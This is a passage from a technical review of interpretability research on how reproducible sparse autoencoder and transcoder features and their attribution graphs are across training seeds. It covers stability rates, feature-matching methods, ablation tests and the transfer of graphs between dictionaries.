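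The mean was about 0.75. Most features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none, and the first group was larger. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. For what appears to be the same setting, they report 52% stable and 10% unstable in one place and 45% and 8% in another. Either way, about half are stable, and roughly four fifths of the rest fall between the cutoffs.

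Many features could recur across seeds mainly because of the SAE training procedure, rather than because of what GPT-2 has learned. To check this, Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The stable fraction fell sharply over a wide range of cosine thresholds, so the agreement in the main experiment depends on the trained model. Automatic explanations of the random model's features could still score well, which is another reason not to treat a high explanation score as a sign of reproducibility.

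### What stable and unstable features do

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much stable and unstable features matter by setting them to zero. Unstable features are active less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so they compared removing a set of stable features with removing four times as many unstable ones. By those averages, the unstable set was active about 1.6 times as often in total. Removing it still had only a small effect on how well the SAE reconstructed the activations, and on GPT-2's next-token predictions when the reconstruction was put back into the model. Removing the stable set had a much larger effect on both. Part of the difference may come from activation size, since stable features more often have very large activations.

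Stable and unstable features also respond to different things. Among features with reasonably accurate explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of explanations for unstable features and 11.3% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. Typical unstable features responded to "Tor" or "wr" at the start of a word, while typical stable ones responded to reflexive pronouns or the phrase "no longer".

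Nobody has repeated the masking experiment on reseeded transcoders, but Shabalin and Piotrowski made a related comparison between neuron features and the rest. They measured the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, it was about 0.3 for both the full transcoder and its neuron features alone, and about 0.05 for the remaining features alone. The neuron features, which are the most likely to recur, thus account for nearly all of the transcoder's agreement with how the MLP responds to small changes in its input.

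Their study of arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B gave a less clear result. In a public transcoder for layer 18, they identified 87 features that write to the directions the model uses for addition. Removing the 63 that closely matched neurons lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 75.2%, while removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard these 24 as artifacts of training. However, removing all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6%, so the 24 seem to share some of the neuron features' function and to matter once those features are gone. Removing one group of features at a time can hide this redundancy, and the same caution applies to the unstable features in GPT-2.

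### Unstable features in a reproducible subspace

A feature can fail to recur because the new dictionary doesn't cover its part of the activation space, or because the dictionary covers that part with different directions, as in the example of two bases for one activation. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. They took the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features and measured how much of another SAE's unstable features lay in that span. The span captured them nearly as well as it captured the first SAE's own unstable features.

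They then built artificial data in which some features must differ across seeds. The data had 100 true features in 32 dimensions, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The 20 in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, although the SAEs recovered a similar low-dimensional region each time. The directions varied because an SAE can choose them in many equally good ways when so many features share a plane.

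In GPT-2, the unstable features occupy a region much larger than a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues used effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set of vectors fills, and found that unstable features fill 59% to 65% of the 768 available dimensions (about 450 to 500), against about 80% for equally large sets of stable features. If two seeds share a subspace this large, their unstable features lie in the same broad region, but that is a far less specific match than both seeds producing a supernode such as Texas. They also point out that the artificial data shows only that the mechanism can produce unstable features, not that it produces all of them in real models.

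### Why the rates differ so much

Published rates of feature recurrence across seeds range from 2% to 75% or more. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) report another set of rates in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained three TopK SAEs at each of several sparsity levels on Pythia-70M and called a feature stable if both of the other runs had a match. The table compares some of the main results, all with TopK and a cosine threshold of 0.7.

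| Dictionary | Features | Directions that must match | Statistic | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder, Gemma 3 4B | 262k | Encoder and decoder | Matched in one other run | 8% |
| SAE, same MLP's output | 262k | Encoder and decoder | Matched in one other run | 5% |
| SAE, Llama 3 8B | 131k | Encoder and decoder | Matched in one other run | 30% |
| SAE, Pythia-160M | 33k | Encoder and decoder | Matched in one other run | 42% |
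| SAE, Pythia-70M | 8k | Decoder | Matched in both other runs | 64% |
| SAE, GPT-2 | 16k | Decoder | Average over 95 other runs | 75% |
| SAE, GPT-2 | 16k | Decoder | Matched in at least 95% of runs | 45–52% |

The last two rows describe the same kind of SAE. A feature that recurs in 80% of runs raises the average but does not count as stable, so the choice of statistic alone changes the figure from 75% to about 50%. Requiring the encoder direction to match as well can only lower the rate. Paulo and Belrose found that encoder and decoder cosines were strongly correlated in their SAEs, so the drop may be small there. It could be larger in a TopK transcoder, where many encoder directions stay close to their random initialization.

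The cosine threshold of 0.7 is a convention. It is far above chance, since the best match among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.15. But two directions that just meet the threshold are not close to identical, since they are about 45 degrees apart and roughly half of each one's squared length is perpendicular to the other. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the threshold, the stable fraction fell for every type of SAE, but the ranking of the types stayed the same.

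Features usually recur less often across seeds in wider dictionaries, although the size of the effect varies. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap as they added features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that at layer 7 of GPT-2, the stable fraction fell only from 45% to 43% as the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 features. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, the same increase lowered the stable fraction from 51% to 32% and raised the unstable fraction from 6% to 47%.

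A wide dictionary can contain a core of features that recur reliably across seeds, even if they are a small percentage of the total. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that if a model's representations are sparse sums of fixed features, dictionaries of increasing size should recover more and more of those features, starting with the most common. In SAEs on two text-embedding models, about 70% of the features in dictionaries of size 4K had matches in every larger dictionary up to 131K. This experiment compared dictionary sizes, not seeds, but the theory would explain why the number of shared transcoder features kept rising while their percentage fell. It doesn't explain why the number rose so slowly, unless the larger transcoders were undertrained or had the wrong sparsity.

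Undertraining is a plausible explanation. Shabalin and Piotrowski's TopK recipe uses about 490 million tokens and the same number of active features at every width, so the average feature in the largest dictionary was active on a thirty-second as many training examples as the average feature in the smallest. In Lim and colleagues' experiments, 15% of features were stable after 50 million training tokens and 76% after a billion, excluding features that matched in only one of the other two runs. But when Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2 for up to 10 billion tokens, the unstable fraction levelled off at about 8%.

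The activation rule also has a large effect. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of features were stable in ReLU SAEs with about 62 active features per token, compared with 52% in TopK SAEs with 64. The ReLU SAEs explained 83% of the variance in the activations, less than the 89% for TopK. JumpReLU SAEs with 58 active features explained nearly as much variance as TopK, 88%, and 62% of their features were stable. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with ReLU than with TopK, and cite earlier reports that over 90% of features recurred in ReLU SAEs on GPT-2. The SAEs in those reports were smaller than Paulo and Belrose's, so the activation rule was not the only difference.

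With TopK, features are less stable when $k$ is larger. This fits the theory, since codes with fewer active features are easier to determine uniquely. On GPT-2, the stable fraction fell from 62% at $k=32$ to 50% at $k=80$. On Pythia-70M, Lim and colleagues found that 64% of features were stable at $k=64$ and only 3.4% at $k=256$. At the larger $k$, 69% of the features were dead, but even among the active ones, only about 16% were stable.

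Finally, two dictionaries may look similar because they were initialised similarly. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a large public collection for the Gemma 2 models, used the same initialisation seed. They suspect that this helped another group match features between SAEs at neighbouring layers. If features keep part of their starting direction, as many did in the TopK transcoders, a shared initialisation produces matches that give no information about the model. A comparison of public dictionaries should therefore first check how each run was initialised.

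The main experiments on reseeding avoid this problem, but they change only the starting weights, not the order of the data. Lim and colleagues expect a common data order to make features easier to match. If so, changing both would give lower rates than those in the table.

### Predicting stability from one run

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so it would help to know from a single dictionary which features would recur. Lim and colleagues trained a simple classifier on six statistics from one run, including how often a feature is active, how strongly, and how much worse the reconstruction is without it. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random stable feature above a random unstable one, where 0.5 is chance. The classifier scored 0.869 on Pythia-70M at $k=64$, compared with 0.610 for activation frequency alone.

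The best single predictor of recurrence was crowding, the average decoder cosine between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, which scored 0.816. Features in crowded regions were more likely to recur. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to offer more ways of choosing directions, as in the artificial plane. They suggest that crowded regions may contain important concepts that every run has to represent. They also rotated one dictionary at random to check whether crowding simply makes accidental matches easier. The rotation keeps the dictionary's crowding but destroys any real correspondence, and crowding then predicted matches no better than chance.

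A classifier trained on Pythia-70M worked nearly as well on two larger Pythia models. On GPT-2, with the statistics rescaled to that model, it scored 0.772, compared with 0.823 for a classifier trained on GPT-2 itself. Classifiers transferred less well across training lengths, and one fitted after 50 million tokens scored only 0.697 on the same SAEs after a billion. All these scores exclude features that matched in some runs but not others, which are presumably the hardest to predict.

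Gerasimov and colleagues could also identify unstable features from their decoder directions alone, and a classifier trained on one seed did about as well on another. In a test on 100 features drawn from the most and least stable, GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy from the features' written explanations.

For TopK transcoders, checking whether a feature matches a neuron is a simple test of whether it recurs across seeds, and it needs only the weights. At 256,000 features, Shabalin and Piotrowski's counts imply that 89% of the features that match a neuron recur, and that the test identifies 62% of all recurring features. For JumpReLU transcoders, it would identify at most a fifth, so failing the test is weak evidence that a feature does not recur.

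### From the dictionary to the graph

The percentage of a dictionary that recurs across seeds can be a poor estimate of the percentage of a graph that recurs, because a pruned graph contains only features that are active and influential on its prompt. In the 256,000-feature transcoder, shared features made up 8% of the dictionary but 20% of activations. At that rate, an average of about 13 of the 64 features active at a token would have a counterpart in the other seed's dictionary, and some of those counterparts might not be active on the prompt.

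Selecting nodes by influence may raise the share that recur in late layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski built up to 200 graphs with each of nine public transcoders and counted how many nodes were neuron features, using a slightly looser threshold of 0.6. For Gemma 3 4B, neuron features made up 56% to 61% of nodes in the last third of the layers at every level of pruning. In the first third, they made up 25% with light pruning and 13% with the heaviest. If neuron features recur about 90% of the time in every layer, as they did at layer 22, then more than half of the late nodes should have counterparts in a reseeded dictionary. Too few early nodes are neuron features to support the same conclusion there. In SAEs on GPT-2, the share of unstable features is also lower in the later layer, at 3% in layer 10 compared with 22% in layer 4.

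The difference matters for multi-step explanations because a path recurs only if all of its nodes do. If each node had a 90% chance of recurring, independently of the others, a three-feature path would recur with probability 0.73. At 20%, the probability would be 0.008. A path like the one from Dallas through Texas to Austin may include features from early or middle layers, so it could be less reproducible than the late features that promote the answer.

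These experiments do not cover cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), the type used to produce the Dallas graph. In two public CLTs, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that features that write more to later layers resemble neurons less, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. Such features might recur less often across seeds, but many JumpReLU features recur without matching any neuron, so a feature can be stable for other reasons.

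The masking results show that unstable features matter little on average over ordinary text, where each one is rarely active, but this may not hold for a single prompt. The feature for country names in Supreme Court citations, for example, would hardly affect that average. On a prompt about such a citation, it could be one of the most influential nodes in the graph, and a graph from another seed might have no corresponding feature.

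## Experiments on matched features: same direction, same activity, same effect

Two features with the same decoder direction can be active on different tokens, and removing one can then change the model's output differently from removing the other. Both differences matter for an attribution graph. Some methods for pairing features across dictionaries measure direction, while others measure activity or effect.

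### Matching by direction

The simplest method pairs each feature in dictionary A with its nearest neighbour in dictionary B, the feature with the largest decoder cosine. Gerasimov and colleagues chose this method because it takes little compute and gives a separate result for each feature, but several features in A can have the same nearest neighbour in B. If A has two similar Texas features and B has only one, both of A's features count as recurring, and the results don't show that the dictionaries divide the concept differently.

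The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity, so no two features share a partner. Suppose feature A1 has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has 0.85 with B1 and 0.3 with B2. Nearest-neighbour matching would assign both A1 and A2 to B1. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A2 with B1 and A1 with B2, even though A1 is closer to B1, because the total similarity is 1.65, compared with 1.2 for the alternative.

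When two dictionaries have the same size, the algorithm gives every feature a partner, even a feature with no real counterpart, so researchers require matched pairs to have a minimum cosine similarity. The algorithm also can't represent a feature that splits into several in the other dictionary.

The choice between the two methods made little difference in SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the sets of features matched by each method had a 97.8% overlap (intersection divided by union). Paulo and Belrose found essentially the same share of recurring features with either method. The difference may be larger for transcoders, which can contain near copies of a feature. In a public transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons with any matching features had 2.5 on average, usually one for each sign of the neuron's activation and occasionally an extra copy.

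Those pairs of opposite sign are a problem for another common measure, the absolute value of the cosine. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses this measure, which counts two features that write in exactly opposite directions as a perfect match. The two features that come from one neuron would therefore match, although one raises whatever the other lowers and their encoder directions are nearly perpendicular.

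Requiring the encoder directions to match too, as Paulo and Belrose do, would separate them. When their encoder and decoder matchings give a feature different partners, both cosine similarities are usually low.

Even this joint test can accept features that behave differently. Two features with identical directions can have different biases or thresholds, so that one is active on tokens where the other is off. Under TopK, a feature's activity also depends on the other features in its dictionary, which differ from one dictionary to the next. The test can also reject features that behave alike, if their encoders differ only along directions in which real activations are usually close to zero.

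### Matching by activity

A more direct way to compare activity is to run both dictionaries on the same text and correlate their features' activations token by token. This works even when the features' directions lie in different spaces. However, two features that are always active together would match even if they push the model in unrelated directions. The method is also unreliable for rare features, which may be active on only a few tokens of the sample.

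The choice of statistic also matters, because AUROC depends only on how tokens are ranked and ignores differences in the activation cutoff. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how well a neuron's activation predicts whether the matching transcoder feature is active. The median AUROC was at least 0.977, yet the feature was typically active only about a third as often as the neuron. Features from two seeds could differ in the same way. If one were active on a third of the other's tokens, and all activations had the same size, the cosine between their activations would be only $\sqrt{1/3} = 0.58$, and many prompts would have a node for one feature and none for the other.

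Optimal transport compares the contexts in which features are active, even when the tokens differ. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) takes the tokens on which a feature is most active and records the language model's hidden state at each one. Each hidden state gets a weight proportional to the feature's activation there, and the weights sum to one. The distance between two features is the least total movement needed to turn one set of weights into the other, where moving weight between similar hidden states counts as little movement. The distance could be small even if one feature's top examples mention Houston and the other's mention Dallas.

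Cao and colleagues prove that estimation error cannot change a match if the best candidate is closer than the runner-up by more than twice the largest error in any distance. For example, if the two distances are 0.20 and 0.30, the match holds as long as each estimate is off by less than 0.05. However, the distance ignores both the decoder direction and the overall strength of the activations.

Cao and colleagues' evidence comes from matching SAEs at different layers, not from different seeds. Between layers 12 and 13 of Gemma 2 2B, a language model judged 58.6% of the optimal-transport matches to be similar in meaning, compared with 20.4% of the matches by decoder cosine. Between layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2, the figures were 68.2% and 66.2%, a difference within the margin of error. When they replaced features with their matches in the same Gemma layers to test function, the model's loss was nearly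 the same for every method they tried, between 2.7477 and 2.7480.

Gerasimov and colleagues cite an anonymous 2026 submission, *Benchmarking cross-seed feature correspondence in sparse autoencoders*, which compares cosine and optimal-transport matching of features across seeds. It judges the matches by the effects of removing features or substituting one for another. Gerasimov and colleagues describe the submission's design but not its results.

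### Removing a feature and its match

To test whether matched features have the same effect, researchers remove each one and compare how the model changes. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, ran this test on SAEs for two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. A vision encoder divides an image into patches and keeps a vector for each patch, much as a language model does for each token. This study is separate from the one on SAE attribution graphs and margins.

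Li trained five SAEs from different seeds in each of three settings. The seed controlled both the starting weights and the order of the data. Li then sampled 128 features from each SAE and used the Hungarian algorithm on decoder cosine similarities to find each feature's match in each of the other four, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

To ablate a feature, Li subtracts its contribution, the activation times the decoder direction, from every token at the SAE's layer and runs the rest of the encoder. The effect $\delta$ is the resulting change in the encoder's output. Li repeats this with the match, starting again from the unedited activations, and calls the second effect $\delta'$. The output error is

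$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2},$$

where the sums run over a set of 500 images that Li did not use for training. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the effects is at most half the size of the first effect. A match with exactly the right effect at half the strength just passes.

| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
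|---|---|---|---|
| Features in each SAE | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Active features per token | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | 512 | 1,338 | 2,016 |
| Pairs that pass | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Pass with up to 8 features as the match | 304 | 1,058 | 1,795 |
| Pass with a weighted sum of all features | 345 | 1,104 | 1,852 |
| Wrong predictions from cosines | 57 (2.2%) | 66 (2.6%) | 86 (3.4%) |
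| Wrong predictions from the layer error | 34 (1.3%) | 23 (0.9%) | 34 (1.3%) |

Every pair that passed had both its encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, but many pairs above 0.7 failed, including 208 of the 512 at DINOv2 layer 6. Features that recur by the usual joint threshold therefore had the same effect 59% of the time in that setting and 89% of the time in the most favourable one.

In Li's development setting, DINOv2 layer 11 with 6,144 features, 41% of pairs passed, and comparing the other settings with it helps explain the spread. Switching from DINOv2 to SigLIP at the same layer and width left the rate at 41%, halving the width raised it to 70%, and moving to layer 6 lowered it to 12%. The layer 6 SAEs also had by far the most active features per token, so the layer itself may not be the cause.

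The rate depends less on the exact bound than on the setting. At DINOv2 layer 6, tightening the bound to 0.1 lowered the rate from 12% to 7.5%, and loosening it to 0.5 raised the rate to 16%. For the narrower SAEs at layer 11, the same two bounds gave rates of 61% and 75%.

### The layer error

Most of the output error is already visible at the layer where the SAE sits. Let $z_t$ and $z'_t$ be the activations of a feature and its match at token $t$, and let $d$ and $d'$ be their decoder directions, each of length 1. Li defines the layer error by putting the two contributions in place of the two effects:

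$$\frac{\sum_t \|z'_t d' - z_t d\|^2}{\sum_t \|z_t d\|^2} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

Here $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two features' activations across all tokens, and $r$ is the L2 norm of the match's activations divided by that of the first feature's. Expanding the square on the left gives the formula. The 1 and the $r^2$ come from the two separate contributions, and the last term comes from their overlap.

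Suppose two features have a decoder cosine of 0.96 and are equally strong, so that $r = 1$. If the cosine between their activations is 0.95, the layer error is $2 - 2(0.96)(0.95) = 0.18$, which is below the bound of 0.25. If the activation cosine is 0.60, the layer error is 0.85. The decoder cosine is the same in both cases, so it can't be used alone to distinguish them.

The formula also shows that a threshold of 0.7 is lenient. For given $c$ and $\rho$, the error is lowest when $r = c\rho$, where it equals $1 - (c\rho)^2$. An error of 0.25 or less therefore requires $c\rho$ to be at least 0.87. Two features with a decoder cosine of 0.7 have a layer error of at least 0.51, even if they are active on exactly the same tokens.

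### Null controls

A match rate is hard to interpret without the rate for features that have no real correspondence. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* recommends reporting every stability score next to the score for random dictionaries. In short training runs, reconstruction appeared to have converged while the decoder cosine similarity between seeds was still within 1.5% of the random level. Longer training raised decoder similarity, but agreement in activity and function lagged behind, so a rise in decoder similarity is weak evidence that the features behave more alike.

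Li used three controls:

- SAEs with decoder directions frozen at random values, so that only the encoders and biases learned. None of the 3,200 pairs passed in any setting.
- SAEs trained on random Gaussian data with the same covariance as the real activations. None of 2,560 pairs passed for SigLIP, and one of 2,560 did for the narrower DINOv2 SAEs. Li did not train this control for DINOv2 layer 6.
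- The original SAEs with the matches shuffled among the sampled features. None of 4,608 pairs passed, compared with 640 of 1,536 correctly matched pairs for the same features.

These results rule out the possibility that almost any two features would pass, but not much more, because the bound is so strict. Random directions almost never have a cosine near 0.87, so the first control was very likely to give zero. The Gaussian control is more informative because it shows that the covariance of the activations is not enough to make two SAEs learn features with the same effects.

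Li also checked the test on altered copies of each SAE. When Li reordered and rescaled the features without changing their contributions, all 640 pairs passed. When Li kept the decoder directions but shuffled the encoders among the features, none passed, even though every pair had a decoder cosine of exactly 1.

### Predicting the effect without running the model

Running the later layers for every ablation is slow, so Li tested two faster ways to predict whether a pair would pass. The first predicts a pass when the decoder cosine is at least 0.96 and the encoder cosine is at least 0.71, thresholds that Li fitted in the development setting. It was wrong for 2.2% to 3.4% of pairs, whereas always predicting failure would be wrong for 12% of pairs at DINOv2 layer 6. Most of the predictor's errors were pairs that it wrongly rejected, including 53 of the 304 that passed at layer 6.

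The second predictor, which Li added after seeing the main results, predicts a pass when the layer error is at most 0.25. It was wrong for 0.9% to 1.3% of pairs, and it also made fewer errors than the cosine rule on new images and on a second sample of features. Some errors are unavoidable because the test is slightly noisy. At DINOv2 layer 6, about 1% of pairs passed on one half of the images and failed on the other. At that layer, computing the layer error took 0.01 seconds per pair, compared with 1.08 seconds to run the later layers on the same hardware.

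At least one error was not noise, since a pair from the narrower DINOv2 SAEs had a layer error of 0.18 but an output error of 0.45 on a third, new set of images. The two effects were nearly the same size, so the later layers must have turned a small difference between the contributions into a larger difference in direction. Li therefore suggests using the layer error to screen pairs and running the full test when the final effect of an edit matters.

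### When the match is several features

A pair might fail because the second SAE splits the first SAE's feature into several features. Li tested this by replacing the single match in two ways. One method selects up to eight features from the second SAE, at each step adding the one that most improves the fit to the original contribution. The other fits a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features.

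Neither the eight-feature version nor the weighted sum helped much. In any setting, at most five more pairs passed with the eight-feature version than with the single match, and between 41 and 62 more passed with the weighted sum. Among pairs with an encoder or decoder cosine of 0.7 or lower, at most 11 passed in any setting, even with the weighted sum.

This can be true even though Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features occupy a reproducible subspace, because a replacement needs the right activity as well as the right direction. The second SAE's features may span the original feature's direction while no fixed combination of them is active on the same tokens. The dictionaries also differ, since Li trained ReLU SAEs on images and Gerasimov and colleagues mainly studied TopK SAEs on text. Li trained each SAE on only about a million distinct tokens, repeated roughly 80 to 100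 times, and more varied data might have given better matches.

Passing the test is also not evidence that a feature matters for a particular behaviour. *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal* (Fujisawa and Kondo) used crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on the activations of two models at once, to look for features specific to a version of Qwen3-4B fine-tuned on mathematics. The features recurred across seeds, but ablating them had no detectable task-specific effect beyond that of a random control of matched magnitude.

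### Additional checks for transcoders

The layer error applies to a per-layer transcoder with little change. The contribution is now part of the MLP's output, and $r$ has to include the lengths of the decoder vectors if these are not 1. To run the full test, a researcher would subtract the contribution from the original model's MLP output and then run that model's later layers. Using the replacement model instead would mix the effect of the contribution with the effect of differences between the seeds' later transcoders.

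A transcoder's encoder directions need to be checked separately from its decoder directions, because the two lie in different spaces. In Li's SAEs, both lie in the same space, and each encoder direction starts out equal to its decoder direction. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* also relies on the shared space when it excludes SAE features whose encoder and decoder directions have a cosine of 0.1 or less. This filter makes no sense for a transcoder.

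Ablating a feature tests only its downstream effects, so it can't detect differences in its incoming edges. The two "Austin" features in the earlier example of correlated components would pass this test with a layer error close to zero, although their graphs show different paths to the answer. To find such differences, a researcher also has to remove upstream components one at a time and compare how far each feature's encoder score falls.

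For a CLT, the decoder comparison has to be made separately for each output layer. Suppose two features write the same vector of length 7 to layer 5 and opposite vectors of length 1 to layer 9. The cosine between their decoder vectors, joined across layers, is $(49 - 1)/50 = 0.96$, which meets Li's threshold even though the features have opposite effects at layer 9. A feature's activity can also depend on other layers. The Cross-Layer TopK design of Zhuo and colleagues ranks features from all layers together, so a feature at layer 3 may switch off because features at layer 30 score higher.

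Published graph experiments also tend to ablate whole supernodes, while Li removed one feature at a time. Matched pairs that pass when tested separately can fail when tested together if their effects partly cancel. Suppose that removing two features in seed A changes a logit by −3 and +2 respectively, while removing their matches in seed B changes it by −2 and +2.5. The errors are 0.11 and 0.06, so both pairs pass. If the effects simply add, removing both features changes the logit by −1 in seed A and +0.5 in seed B. The error is then 2.25, and the changes have opposite signs.

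The errors Li reports are also totals over hundreds of images, in which the images with the largest effects count most. An attribution graph describes a single prompt, and a matched pair that passes overall can still fail on that prompt.

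## Experiments on graphs: carrying edges from one seed's dictionary to another's

Two matched features can have the same effect on a model's output and still receive different edges, so a comparison of graphs has to include the edges. In a November 2026 study of SAE attribution graphs and margins, Li compares the edges for SAEs on a small language model. Li rebuilds as much of one seed's graph as possible from another's and measures what is missing.

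### The dictionaries and the graph

Li trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, which has six layers and a 512-number vector for each token. Each of eight runs produced one SAE for layer 3 and one for layer 4, each with 16,384 features, 32 of them active per token. All eight runs reconstruct about equally well, leaving about 11% of the variance unexplained at layer 3 and 16% at layer 4, so a poor run can't explain the differences between their graphs.

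The six runs with different starting weights also shuffle the training data differently, so comparing any two of them mixes both sources of randomness. The other two runs differ only in data order, and that difference is fairly small because both read the data in the same sequence of blocks, each about a million activations long, and shuffle only within a block.

The graph is again the matrix $W = EJD$, where $D$ holds the layer-3 decoder directions and $E$ holds the layer-4 encoder directions. $J$ covers only the effect of a token's vector after layer 3 on the same token's vector after layer 4. The entry $W_{ji}$ is the change in the encoder score of layer-4 feature $j$ per unit of activation of layer-3 feature $i$. Unlike an edge in an attribution graph, $W_{ji}$ does not include the source feature's activation, so a weakly active feature counts as much here as a strongly active one.

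With 16,384 features at each layer, $W$ has about 268 million entries. At one token, an attribution graph shows only the 1,024 (32 × 32) entries between active features. Li computed the graphs at 1,024 tokens, each from a different passage that was not in the SAEs' training data.

### Sparse maps and the transfer theorem

Unlike one-to-one matching, Li's sparse maps let several of seed B's features together represent one of seed A's, as the example of two bases for one activation requires. The maps approximate each decoder direction in A as a weighted sum of a few decoder directions in B, with nonnegative weights. This gives $D_A \approx D_B M$, where the matrix $M$ holds the weights. (Earlier, $M$ denoted a transcoder's Jacobian.) A second matrix $N$ does the same for the encoder directions, so $E_A \approx N E_B$.

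Li finds the weights with a greedy search. For each direction in A, the search picks the closest direction in B and fits its weight. It then adds the direction that best fits the remainder, refits all the weights, and repeats. It stops when it has used 32 directions or when the remainder is at most 0.436 times as long as the original, which is what a single direction would leave if its cosine with the original were 0.9.

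If the maps are exact, the graph transfers exactly:

$$W_A = E_A J D_A = (N E_B)\, J\, (D_B M) = N W_B M.$$

The proof is just this substitution, which works because $J$ is the same for both seeds. The two dictionaries can have different numbers of features.

Suppose a layer-3 Texas feature in seed A has the decoder direction $0.6\,b_1 + 0.8\,b_2$, where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are perpendicular decoder directions in seed B. Suppose also that both seeds have a layer-4 feature with the same encoder direction, and that its edges from $b_1$ and $b_2$ in seed B are 1.0 and 0.5. The edge from A's Texas feature must be $0.6 \times 1.0 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 1.0$. One-to-one matching would pair the Texas feature with $b_2$, its nearest neighbour, and predict an edge of $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$.

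The limit of 32 directions is essential because seed B has 16,384 directions in a space of 512 dimensions. Without a limit, practically any direction, even a random one, could be written exactly as a combination of them, so a perfect transfer would not be evidence that the two seeds had learned related features.

The maps that Li fitted are far from exact, especially for encoder directions.

| Directions needed from the other seed | Layer-3 decoder directions | Layer-4 encoder directions |
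|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 12% |
| Two to four | 15% | 5% |
| Five to 32 | 36% | 8% |
| Tolerance not met with 32 | 29% | 76% |

Li decided in advance that the maps should cover at least half of the directions of each type, using a median of four or fewer directions from the other seed. The maps failed this criterion because they covered only 24% of the encoder directions, and the decoder directions they covered needed a median of five. Recombination was about as common between seeds as between dictionaries of different sizes. When Li mapped SAEs with 2,048 features onto the larger ones, 86% of the covered decoder directions needed more than one counterpart, compared with 88% between two seeds of the larger SAEs.

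### How much of the graph transfers

Li measures a transfer with the graph reconstruction score. Let $A_t$ be the part of seed A's graph under comparison at token $t$, and let $\hat{A}_t$ be the version rebuilt from seed B. The score is

$$s = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \|A_t - \hat{A}_t\|_F^2}{\sum_t \|A_t\|_F^2},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the entries. If the true edges are 3 and 4 and the rebuilt edges are 3 and 2, the score is $1 - 4/25 = 0.84$. An exact transfer scores 1, an empty graph scores 0, and a rebuilt graph that is worse than an empty one has a negative score. Because the errors are squared, the largest edges count most. Six seeds give 30 ordered pairs, and Li averages the score over them.

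| Part of seed A's graph | Features kept in seed B | Method | Different seeds | Same start, different data order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole graph | All | One-to-one matching | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Whole graph | All | Sparse maps | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Active features | All | Sparse maps | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Active features | Active only | One-to-one matching | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Active features | Active only | Sparse maps | 0.47 | 0.51 |

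On the whole graph, sparse maps reconstruct more than twice as much as one-to-one matching. Some of that gain comes from the maps' flexibility. Li randomly rotated seed B's directions to destroy any correspondence with seed A, then fitted new maps, which still scored 0.13. This is the fairest baseline for the 0.57 because the search could still choose the best available directions. Maps that used the same number of randomly chosen directions scored at most 0.003.

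The score also depends on how many directions the maps may use. In a preliminary sample, it was 0.25 with one direction, 0.40 with four and 0.57 with 32, and it was still rising by about 0.05 with each doubling. A higher limit would presumably raise the score further, but a feature that can only be matched by combining 60 counterparts can hardly be considered the same feature in both dictionaries.

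Most edges in the whole graph connect features that are inactive at the token being studied, so the scores for active features are more relevant to attribution graphs. With all of seed B's features available, the sparse maps reconstruct 0.85 of the graph between seed A's active features. This score is higher than the one for the whole graph, possibly because features that are often active are easier to rebuild. It falls to 0.47 when seed B keeps only its own active features, as a published attribution graph would.

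The results are consistent across seeds. Li averaged the masked score separately for each source run, and every average was between 0.44 and 0.48, so the fall isn't due to one unusual run.

Graphs from transcoders that share starting weights agree only slightly more than graphs from different seeds. The pair that differs only in data order scores 0.51 with active features alone, compared with 0.47 for different seeds. However, there is only one such pair, and its two directions are not independent.

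Longer training might raise all these scores. Li's SAEs trained on 200 million activations, compared with 8.2 billion tokens for the public SAEs on the same model. At layer 3, the share of features whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with one in the other run rose to 20% during training for different seeds and fell to 30% for the pair with the same starting weights. The two shares were still getting closer when training stopped.

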